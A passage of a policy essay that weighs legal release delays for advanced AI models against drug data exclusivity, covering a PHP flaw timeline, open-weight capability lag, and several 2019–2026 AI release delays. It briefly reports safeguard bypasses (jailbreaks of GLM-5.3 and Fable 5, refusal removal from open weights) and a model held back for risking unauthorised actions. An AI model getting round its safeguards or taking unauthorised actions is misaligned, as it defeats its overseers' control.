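Software security already uses a similar delay. Researchers who find a flaw tell the maintainers privately and withhold the details until a fix is ready. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, fixed two critical flaws together called PHP2Shell, which could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The delay applied to details of the flaws, not to AI models, but the defenders' task was the same.

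The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives most of the dates:

- 2024: a developer notices the first signs of the problem. Nobody finds a way to exploit it, the security team can't agree on a repair, and the work stalls repeatedly.
- 30 July 2026: the security company Calif begins an audit of PHP.
- 11 August: Calif reports a working attack. OpenAI independently reports the same underlying cause on the same day.
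- 20 October: the flaws' identification numbers begin circulating online, two days before the planned release.
- 21 October: the project publishes the repairs a day early.

Calif took 12 days to find the attack, and the maintainers took another 71 to publish a fix, even though it was their top priority. The flaws were in memory management and error handling, which nearly every request to a PHP server uses, so a careless change could have broken many websites. The team was also small and had worked through more than 100 invalid, duplicate or irreproducible reports since 1 July.

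Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before the leak and four days before the repairs, as Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, infers that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. After the leak, the security company OffSeq received the first suspicious request on its decoy servers about 16 hours before the repairs came out, according to its *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026).

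Whittaker still thinks the private period worked. The largest web hosts were meant to get the fixes before the public did, the secret largely held, and no wave of mass break-ins followed at first. He also credits luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been an overreaction. The lack of mass attacks can't settle that, because either the head start or a smaller threat than people feared could explain it.

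Defenders still had work to do after PHP published the repairs. Website operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to confirm that they had installed it, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire reported that there was mass activity by attackers shortly after the release and that many servers were running outdated versions. One of the repairs was incomplete, and PHP corrected it a month later, according to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026).

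Suppose a release delay for an AI model that could find these flaws had started on 11 August. A 30-day delay would have ended on 10 September, almost six weeks before any repair existed. A 90-day delay would have ended on 9 November, after the main release but before the correction. Commey's formula with the starting values gives the 30-day delay a success rate of 0.18, but in this case it could not have succeeded.

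### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Replacing cryptography takes far longer than patching a program. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

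The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so organisations can't fix them without changing method. They have to move to "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics designed to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027, instead of "several years out". Both companies still need months to do this, even though they are rich and knew of the weaknesses before almost anyone else.

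Governments had set much later dates for everyone else. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption, but the existing deadlines still stand, according to AiSeek's Japanese news summary, *NSA、国家安全保障システム全体で耐量子暗号への即時移行を要請* (2026). New purchases for American national security systems must meet the newer standards from 2027, and older systems have until 2030. Britain's deadline for its most urgent replacements is 1 January 2031. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

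DiMolfetta also reports the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. They can read these messages once they have a working attack. An organisation that replaces its cryptography in time protects its future messages but not those already collected. Commey's formula would still count the replacement as a full success.

If replacement takes four years on average, μ is 0.25. With Commey's starting value of 0.95 for λ, a one-year delay would have a 0.15 probability of success, and an unlimited delay 0.21. These inputs are only illustrative, but there is reason to doubt that such a secret would last four years. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and they point out in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers also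 expect the attacks to improve.

Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The provider of a hosted model can keep refusing such requests for as long as replacing the vulnerable cryptography takes, while the public uses the model for everything else. If the weights are open, users could remove the model's refusals, as researchers did with Llama 2. When a weakness takes years to repair, the case for a delay is therefore much stronger for open weights than for hosted access.

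## How soon the same capability appears elsewhere

In cyber tests during 2026, the best downloadable models matched closed models about four to seven months older. If one country imposed a one-year delay on its own developers, people there could download a foreign equivalent before the year ended. Drug exclusivity avoids this problem because a company must get each country's approval before it sells a copy of a drug there.

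### Routes to a substitute

A rival developer can reach the same capability through its own research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Customers could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 23 April, according to data from the research institute Epoch AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for the British government, recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability with these two models. GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse, so it was only a partial substitute for Mythos Preview. An American law could have bound both companies.

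The legal delay could not have bound Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison.

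Distillation requires access to the original model's answers. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that researchers at Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. A White House memorandum of April 2026 asserted that distilled models do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, and gives the cyber ability of the earlier GLM-5.1 as an example. A delay before public hosted access would limit distillation, since only approved users could collect the model's answers, but a delay that covered only open weights would not.

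Weights can also be stolen or leaked. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and a copy was on public file-sharing networks about a week later. Giving selected defenders the weights themselves, rather than hosted access, adds to this risk.

Each extra route shortens the expected wait. Commey treats the routes as independent, so an attacker's total rate of finding a substitute is the sum of the separate rates:

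λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ.

Suppose a capability can appear elsewhere by four independent routes, each of which takes four years on average, a rate of 0.25 a year. Their combined rate is 1 a year, so the average wait for the first is one year. Closing one route lengthens that wait only to 16 months. In practice, the routes overlap. A public launch exposes a model both to distillation and to customers who resell their access, so postponing the launch can lengthen the wait by more than the formula suggests.

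### The AISI tests of July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from June 2026 and DeepSeek V4-Pro from April. The first test had 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography, at four levels from technical beginner to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of words) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

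In the second test, the models attacked simulated computer networks without human help. One network, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not been among the best at hacking.

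AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from GLM-5.2's results on the two tests. The institute trusts the network test less, because it has few networks and because a model may get stuck because it plans poorly rather than because it lacks hacking skill. The networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level, where a dangerous new capability would be most likely to appear. The figure for 2025, a lag of six to ten months, comes from unpublished internal AISI tests.

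The July results could not show whether open models would also match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. By November, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about five months after Mythos 5 came out. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two on three new networks with stronger defences, and neither completed the hardest. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held while open models had become more capable.

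### Why other estimates differ

Other estimates of the lag range from two to ten months, partly because researchers use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may make their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

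The lag may also depend on the kind of ability, but the evidence conflicts on whether it is longer for cyber ability or for general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model from December 2025 but similar in cyber ability to one from February 2026, which implies a shorter lag in cyber. Epoch AI's figures suggest the reverse. It found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, put GLM-5.3 further behind than that on Epoch's cyber index. The Epoch figures cover different models and periods, which may explain part of the contrast.

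Researchers also measure the lag differently. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between the release of a model's weights and the earlier public release of the first closed model with the same score. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November. It was still the best open model on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Raschka used an index of general ability, which may be why his figure is so much lower than the five months between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5. Moonshot had also removed hacking material from the training data, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

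The table adds three estimates. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reported a Lyptus Research study that used 291 hacking tasks.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
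| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General | 4–6 months (public tests), 8–10 (private tests) |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release |

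All of these figures are shorter than the average wait of 13 months that Commey assumed for sophisticated adversaries. If the average wait is five months, his formula gives selected defenders only about an even chance of finishing first, however long the legal delay is.

Most of these studies measure the lag from a closed model's release, whereas a legal delay would begin earlier, perhaps when the developer finishes testing. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores sooner with private models. The lag measured from the end of testing is therefore probably longer than the published figures. A delay could lengthen it further because rivals would have no public model to learn from. But Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, and a comparable open model still appeared within about five months.

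### Kimi K3 and the time an attacker needs

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 16 July 2026. It published the weights 11 days later (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Anyone could then download the model, but few people could run it at home. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, each stored in half a byte, so the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, as much as about 44 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. Moonshot recommends 64 or more specialised chips, according to i-SCOOP. Users have made compressed versions, but these still need several data-centre chips, according to Thunder Compute, which rents out such chips.

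Commey uses Kimi K3 to distinguish getting the weights from using them. In his model, a person gains the capability when they find their own substitute or get the published weights running, whichever comes first. A state agency with a data centre might get the weights running in days. An amateur might have to rent computers or wait for a smaller model. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put that wait at a year or less, based on how long it took for a model that fits on a consumer graphics card to match the earlier frontier.

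Attackers can rent hardware, so a lack of it may not hold them back for long. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build a working attack on the Firefox browser from published security fixes, using about $1,000 of computing.

An average score is also a poor guide to whether a model can do what a particular attacker wants. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code. The test gives credit for partial progress towards an attack, and Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running the attacker's own code on the target, so an attacker who needed that ability could not have used it in place of the strongest models, which reached that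 stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

For ordinary work, a lag of a few months mattered less once open models were good enough for the job. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the frontier at its release in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Attackers, too, need a model that is good enough for their purpose, and such a model may be well below the frontier.

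### Why a foreign drug copy is easier to stop

Drug exclusivity limits what the regulator may approve but doesn't prohibit anyone from copying the drug. During Halvorin's five years of American exclusivity, a factory in another country may already be making the same tablet legally, but its owner can't sell the tablet in American pharmacies without FDA approval. The original company loses sales in the other country but keeps its protection at home.

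Developers can publish model weights without a regulator's approval, and a file published in Beijing is available in Boston the same day. A law could forbid American companies to host or use the file. Selected defenders and ordinary businesses would probably obey, but criminals would download it from somewhere else.

A delay imposed by one country could also hold back a model weaker than one already available from another country. In December 2026 the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure. An American delay on open weights would have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo while Kimi stayed online.

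### How treaties spread data protection

Governments extended drug data protection abroad through trade treaties. The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) took effect in 1995 and binds members of the World Trade Organization. Under Article 39.3, a government that requires unpublished test data before approving a drug with a new active ingredient must protect the data "against unfair commercial use" if producing them took considerable effort. It must also keep those data secret, with some exceptions.

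The article sets no number of years and does not mention exclusivity. The United States and the EU argue that it still requires data exclusivity. India and Argentina read it as a ban on dishonest use of the data, which would still let a regulator rely on an earlier approval to approve a generic. The United States brought a WTO complaint against Argentina, but their 2002 settlement did not resolve the disagreement. The poorest countries don't have to apply the rule to medicines until 2033.

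American trade agreements set the minimum period of data exclusivity that had been missing. The North American Free Trade Agreement of 1992 normally required at least five years, and later agreements with Chile, Australia and several Central American countries had similar terms. Guatemala repealed its data exclusivity in 2004 and restored it the next year under American pressure, before Congress voted on the Central American agreement. The United States could insist on these terms because its partners wanted access to its market.

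Efforts to extend data protection for drugs through trade agreements did not always succeed. China promised six years of protection when it joined the WTO in 2001, but its regulator was still consulting on detailed rules in 2025. The Trans-Pacific Partnership would have required up to eight years for biological drugs, but the other members suspended that clause after the United States withdrew in 2017. The 2018 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada originally included ten years of protection for these drugs, but Democrats in Congress had the clause removed.

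Drug exclusivity still works when some countries don't adopt it, because each country's rule governs its own market. India's refusal to adopt it does not bring an Indian generic into American pharmacies any sooner. With AI, a single country that refuses to join could defeat the delay everywhere if a capable developer there released its model's weights. Other governments would notice the release at once, but by then anyone could have downloaded the weights.

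### The US–China talks

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an effective delay on open weights would need China's agreement. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported that month. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but that this agreement appeared in neither government's written statements.

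None of these reported commitments covers the publication of weights. The two governments could use the dialogue to negotiate a delay and the incident channel to warn each other that a dangerous capability had appeared. But they have not agreed which capabilities a delay would cover, how long it would last or what the penalty for a breach would be, whereas TRIPS at least has a dispute procedure. The United States would also be asking for more than it asks at home, since its voluntary review of new models leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Chinese developers have taken some precautions themselves, such as Moonshot's removal of hacking data and Z.ai's two-week wait, but PHP's maintainers needed 71 days to publish their repairs.

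## Release delays already tried in AI

Since 2019, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government have kept finished AI models from the public at least seven times. None of these delays began with a fixed end date. Those that have ended lasted between 13 days and about nine months. Most ended when the developer had improved its safeguards or testers had finished their work, which makes them more like FDA approval than drug exclusivity.

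### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, on 14 February 2019, but published only a small version. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, warned that such technology could be used for disinformation or propaganda once it matured, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. OpenAI called its plan a "staged release". It published larger versions in May and August, which gave people time to study each one, and shared the model with selected partners. It released the weights of the largest version on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

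OpenAI had promised only to discuss the strategy again after six months. It published the full model after finding no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller ones. Two computer scientists from Brown University had already put their own replica of the largest version online in late August. A six-month legal term would have ended about a week before the replica appeared, but a one-year term would have held back OpenAI's version until February 2020, even though anyone could download the replica.

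### Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected defenders. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. It set no date for a public release and did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It planned to release models of that class to ordinary users once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

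By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla alone fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, according to R&D World (2026). In its May update, Anthropic said that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch the flaws. PHP's maintainers had the same difficulty. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations.

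The public got a model of the same class on 9 June, 63 days after the April announcement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When a request concerns hacking, or most topics in biology and chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 lacks the hacking safeguards and went only to the Glasswing partners. In October Anthropic moved those partners into a wider programme with three levels of access, which security professionals can apply for.

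A 90-day legal delay counted from 7 April would have held Fable 5 back until 6 July, almost four weeks longer than it was, even though its safeguards blocked the hacking ability that had caused the concern. After that date, the law would have let Anthropic sell the version without those safeguards to anyone.

The software developer Simon Willison defended the restriction, though he had no access himself. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, he called the security risks credible and the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

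### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* created a voluntary process for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The NSA director uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. The order says that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

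An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days for review, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a client briefing from a Washington lobbying firm. Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. By one count cited in R&D World, the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases was 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. A developer could therefore have had a better model ready before a 90-day review ended.

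The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners and sets no wait between that release and the public one, though news reports often described the 30 days as a wait before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could give the government one day, or none, without breaking any rule. Like the drug exclusivity terms of 1984, the number came out of bargaining, but it does not require anyone to wait.

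### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

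The letter gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then ran the same tests on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code.

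Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside experts also doubted the danger. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

The directive had no end date, but InfoQ (2026) quotes Sacks, who still advised Trump on technology, as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem so that the government could lift the controls and Fable could return to general release. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were very strong. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again.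 It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

The directive was like a product recall because it withdrew a model people were already using. A waiting period before launch would have prevented the directive only if somebody had found Amazon's technique in that time. Anthropic says the government, the UK's AISI and others had already spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards. Under a fixed 30-day suspension, customers would have known when to expect the model back, but Fable 5 would have stayed offline until 12 July, 11 days after the repaired version returned.

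Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. It said this directive did not meet that standard.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, but at the government's request it first released the model to about 20 companies that officials had approved. The company had been showing the model to the government for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release. It had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) noted that the list of approved companies went beyond the voluntary review in the June order.

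OpenAI promised a broad release "in the coming weeks" but gave no date. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it objected to making this kind of government process "the long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and cyber defenders. OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest route to a wide release while working with officials on a repeatable process for later models. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that officials were deciding company by company who could use the newest model, without any law or oversight.

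The preview lasted 13 days. CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models.

Thirteen days allowed time for more testing but few repairs. With Commey's starting values, selected defenders would have about an 8 percent chance of finishing within that time and before adversaries. A fixed 30-day delay starting with the preview would have given them until 26 July. If the delay had started when OpenAI first showed the model to officials, about a month before the preview, it would have been over or nearly over by 26 June, and OpenAI could have launched to everyone roughly as planned.

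### The August framework

On 4 August the White House showed selected companies the voluntary framework that the June order called for. The framework covers only closed models. Axios reported that the government would review each model for 30 days before release. During the review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it.

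Officials asked for models as close to public release as possible, so the 30 days could not easily overlap with the earlier stages of a developer's own testing. That makes the 30 days more likely to postpone a launch.

The White House did not publish the framework or let those at the meeting scan or photograph it. Axios found that by September, companies were working largely from memory. The framework applies to models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks but defines neither term clearly. One source summed up the definition as the government telling companies, "you know when you're making" a new frontier model. Smaller developers that had not attended the meeting did not know the thresholds or which trusted partners would get early access.

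The framework also states that it does not restrict open-weight models after their release. Officials told the companies that they were considering extending it to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. But a voluntary scheme depends on developers wanting good relations with Washington. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese open models, in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

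A compulsory 30-day delay with the same coverage would have the same gap, because it would apply only to models that a provider can still withdraw after release.

### Whether the framework is a licence

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), written by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The June order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market, and two weeks after that OpenAI accepted a government-approved customer list. Conner infers from this sequence that the action against Anthropic served as a threat, which led OpenAI to agree. He adds that secret rules would let an administration favour a political ally or a company in which the president's family had invested.

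The White House says companies decide for themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the approved customer list. Still, calling the system "licensing" overstates how complete it is. A licensing law would normally require every developer of a covered model to apply, but the framework leaves out open models and probably many companies with less advanced ones. The government has shown that it can stop a release when it wants to, but it has no general rule for when it will. BGR's briefing, written from the industry's side, noted the worry in June that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

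Supporters of the review cite the speed of AI development. Simon Koser, a co-founder of the AI company Tzafon, told R&D World that voluntary agreements at least let the government measure progress and risk. RUSI accepts that governments may need early access but criticises the secret threshold. It contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, which sets out publicly when the EU's AI Office may evaluate a model.

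A published delay, equal for every developer, would remove some of the discretion that Conner objects to, since officials could no longer release one company's model early and hold back a rival's. Officials would still decide which models the delay covered and who got early access. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

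### Delays that developers chose

Apart from later launches in the EU and the UK, developers have postponed releases without government pressure. In July 2025, for the second time that summer, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model since GPT-2. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company needed more safety tests and was "not yet sure how long it will take us", according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

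In August 2025, Elon Musk said in a social media post that his company xAI would publish the weights of Grok 3 in about six months. No regulator or customer could have enforced that promise.

By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing new models while restricting their most dangerous abilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that on 1 September Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. The same day, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported a similar plan for OpenAI's new model. OpenAI had also paused some large training runs for future versions of Astra and restarted the main one on 28 August under stricter security rules.

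Restricting particular abilities did not solve every problem. On 28 September, OpenAI held back a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI gave no end date for the delay, and in November it introduced a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The worry this time was the model's own behaviour, which a head start for defenders would not have addressed. A fixed delay would have expired whether or not OpenAI had corrected that behaviour.

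Anthropic disclosed two delays on 30 November. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, with no end date. It had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Johnson (2026) reported the six weeks as a release delay in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied them to pretraining in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said the company could wait longer if its safety and security work was not good enough by January.

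The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Its median estimate was that a six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its rivals have not promised to wait. Amodei presented the delay partly as an example for them to follow.

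The estimate concerns capabilities that do not exist yet, so it is weak evidence about release delays. It does suggest that a delay by one company achieves much less than its length implies. A fixed term would have given customers a date for the paused releases, but Anthropic would have had to choose that date before it knew how long the classifiers would take to improve.

### The delays compared

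| Case | Who decided | Length announced | Length that resulted | Who had access meanwhile | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | None | 264 days | Selected partners; the public had smaller versions | No strong evidence of misuse |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | OpenAI | None | About three weeks past the planned date | OpenAI | Completion of further safety work |
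| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | None | 63 days until Fable 5; hacking abilities stayed restricted | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | New safeguards |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Commerce Department | None | 19 days for Fable 5; 14 days until Mythos 5's partial return | No customers at first, then some US organisations (Mythos 5 only) | A new classifier and government agreement |
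| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI, at the government's request | "Coming weeks" | 13 days | About 20 approved companies | Further government testing |
| June order and August framework | White House, with voluntary participants | Up to 30 days | Varies by model | Government reviewers | End of the review |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | None | No release date given; later version introduced in November | OpenAI | No end announced |
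| New Anthropic models, November 2026 | Anthropic | Until its classifiers improve | Still running in early December | Anthropic, with limits on internal use of one model | Not yet over |

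## What is covered and when the clock starts

A compulsory release delay would need a legal definition of the capabilities it covers and an event that starts the period. The August framework managed without clear definitions because it was voluntary, but a developer facing penalties would contest unclear terms. Drug companies have sued the FDA over the meaning of "active ingredient" and over which of two official dates started their five years of exclusivity.

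### New chemical entities

The 1984 act gave five years of exclusivity to a drug only if the FDA had never approved its active ingredient, "including any ester or salt" of that ingredient. Salts and esters are close variants of a molecule. Chemists make them by replacing a hydrogen atom in an acid (Ward, 2023, *Defining Active Ingredient*).

The FDA turned this wording into a test of the "active moiety", roughly the core of the molecule that produces the drug's effect, without any attachments that make it a salt or an ester. A "new chemical entity" is a drug with no previously approved active moiety. Under the current regulation, the eCFR's *New drug product exclusivity*, the five years run from the first approval of a drug containing the moiety. A later drug with the same moiety can get only the three-year period, and only if its maker ran or largely paid for the necessary trials.

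Only the first approval earns five years because the FDA concluded in 1989 that Congress did not mean to give minor variations of known compounds such long exclusivity. The difference between five-year and three-year exclusivity is often more than two years, because the FDA can review a generic application during the three-year period but not during the five-year one.

### Vyvanse and Vascepa

In February 2007 the FDA approved Vyvanse, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Its molecule, lisdexamfetamine, joins an amino acid to dextroamphetamine, a much older stimulant, and the body converts it back into dextroamphetamine. The generic company Actavis applied to copy Vyvanse in January 2009, but the FDA returned the application because the drug's five years of exclusivity had not passed. Vyvanse had sales of about $505 million a year at the time, according to Fierce Pharma's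 *Court rebuffs Actavis on Vyvanse*.

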